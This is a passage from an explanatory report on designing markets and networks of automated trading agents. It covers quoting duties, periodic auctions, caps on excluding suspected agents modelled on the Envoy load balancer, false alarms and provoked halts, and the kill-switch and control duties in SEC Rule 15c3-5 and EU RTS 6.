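A duty to quote works best when the suspicion is false. A market maker that believes 19% of its customers are informed, when the true share is 5%, would earn money if it had to keep quoting, and its profits would show that it was wrong. If the suspicion is correct, somebody has to bear the losses. In the illustration, uninformed customers could cover those losses from their own gains from trade if no more than 25% of arriving customers were informed. Above 25%, the market maker's losses would exceed those customers'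 gains at any half-spread. Exchanges can compensate market makers for the duty with rebates or other privileges, but agents that deal outside exchanges often have nobody to compensate them.

### Periodic auctions

An operator could also replace continuous trading with auctions at fixed intervals. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed this for stock markets in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), with intervals as short as a tenth of a second. Because each auction sets a single price, being slightly faster than other traders is worth much less.

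Periodic auctions help more when the interval between them is long compared with the fast agent's speed advantage. Suppose one agent takes one minute to respond to news and another takes four. In continuous trading, the fast agent can accept the slow agent's outdated offer every time. With hourly auctions, it can do so only if the news arrives between one and four minutes before an auction, which happens 5% of the time if news arrives at random. With auctions every ten minutes, the figure is 30%. An interval of a tenth of a second would be far too short to help.

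Auctions also bring buyers and sellers together when few of them are active. However, they delay trades. An agent buying computing time for tomorrow may be able to wait, but one that has to reroute a delivery now cannot. Auctions also offer little protection from a counterpart whose private information stays valuable for days, so suspicion of such a counterpart could still drive participants away.

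### A cap on how many agents may be excluded

Software engineers face a similar problem with load balancers, programs that divide requests among servers. A load balancer can stop using servers that return errors, but this sends more work to the remaining servers, which may then fail too.

Envoy, a widely used open-source load balancer, limits this risk. When its check for unusually faulty servers is on, Envoy by default excludes a server for 30 seconds after five server errors in a row, and for longer if it fails repeatedly. By default, the check can exclude at most about 10% of the servers at a time. Separately, when fewer than half of the servers appear healthy, Envoy sends requests to all of them, because a few good servers could not handle all the work.

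In a hypothetical network subject to the cap, 100 agents share 900 orders an hour equally, and each can fill 12 an hour before it starts missing deadlines. The operator excludes agents that others suspect of cheating, and late deliveries are grounds for suspicion. A rumour then spreads that 30 of the agents are cheating.

| Most agents the operator may exclude | Agents left | Orders per agent | Orders lost if all 30 suspects cheat |
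|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9.0 | 270 |
| 10 | 90 | 10.0 | 200 |
| 20 | 80 | 11.3 | 113 |
| 25 | 75 | 12.0 | 60 |
| No limit | 70 | 12.9 | None to the suspects, but the rest are overloaded |

Without a limit, the other 70 agents each receive about 13 orders, miss deadlines and come under suspicion themselves. Each exclusion increases the load on the rest, so a cascade empties the network even if the rumour was false. Capping each agent at 10 orders prevents this. But if the rumour was true, 20 cheats remain and the network loses 22% of its orders.

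To prevent overload, the cap must be no larger than the network's spare capacity:

1 − orders / total capacity = 1 − 900/1,200 = 25%.

If demand rises to 1,100 orders, spare capacity falls to about 8%, and even a cap of 10 agents is too high. The operator would need to lower the cap when the network is busy. If there are more suspected agents than the cap allows, the operator should first exclude those with the strongest evidence against them.

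The comparison with servers has limits. Unlike a faulty server, which returns errors, a dishonest agent may steal and then open another account. A deceiver could also fill the cap with disposable accounts to keep its better ones in use. The cap applies only to the operator's exclusions, so if agents can choose their own partners, each can still refuse everyone it suspects.

### False alarms, provoked halts and honest agents cut off

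When cheats are rare, even an accurate detector can exclude more honest agents than cheats. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents cheat, and a detector excludes 95% of cheats and 2% of honest agents. On average it excludes 9.5 cheats and 19.8 honest agents, so about two thirds of the excluded agents are honest. If others treat exclusion as proof of guilt, those honest agents may also lose partners elsewhere.

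Some people may profit from provoking a halt. In Wang and Saxena's calm market, selling 500 shares, worth about $50,000, would lower the price by 20 cents, enough to trigger the freeze. A trader who bought the shares back soon afterwards would lose perhaps $100 and would stop 400 rivals for ten minutes. A less sensitive trigger would make this more expensive, but it would also react later to a real crash. In a network where accusations trigger exclusion, a false report could cost even less. An operator could require accusers to put up a deposit, although honest agents might then be slower to report a real threat.

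Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions have already limited third parties' automated access to customer accounts, and that responsibility for losses caused by agents remains unsettled. One possible reason for the limits is Barr's warning that banks may be unable to confirm whether a customer has authorised an agent. If this is the motive, the problem resembles adverse selection, because the agent's operator knows whether the customer gave permission and the bank does not. The bank may therefore refuse authorised agents along with unauthorised ones. Reliable proof of an agent's identity and authority would reduce the need for such broad refusals.

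### Duties on algorithmic traders

Rules for automated trading already require some of the controls that designers of agent networks discuss. The main US rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers with access to a market. The EU's RTS 6, a 2017 regulation, applies to investment firms that use algorithmic trading.

| Question | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which orders must the firm block? | Orders above preset credit or capital limits, and apparent errors in price or size | Orders outside limits on price, value and volume, and excessive numbers of messages |
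| Must it have a kill switch? | The rule does not separately require one | Yes, the firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once |
| How does it check its controls? | Regular reviews and a yearly certification by the chief executive | Testing, real-time monitoring and a yearly self-assessment |
| How does trading resume? | The rule sets no common procedure | If a program stops after too many repeated trades, a designated employee must turn it back on |

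RTS 6 also requires stress tests at twice the firm's highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. These rules apply to language models as well as conventional programs if the firm and its trading are in scope. They do not cover an agent that orders factory parts or books freight. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading with little or no human intervention, so an agent whose owner reviews and approves every order may also fall outside the rules.

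Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. In November 2026, the FCA set out its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI*.

A market maker's kill switch also removes offers that other traders rely on, as the automatic pauses of May 2010 did. RTS 6 requires firms to test that their programs keep working under stress and do not contribute to disorderly trading. But each firm tests only its own programs, so the tests cannot show what would happen if 20 competitors used their kill switches in the same minute.
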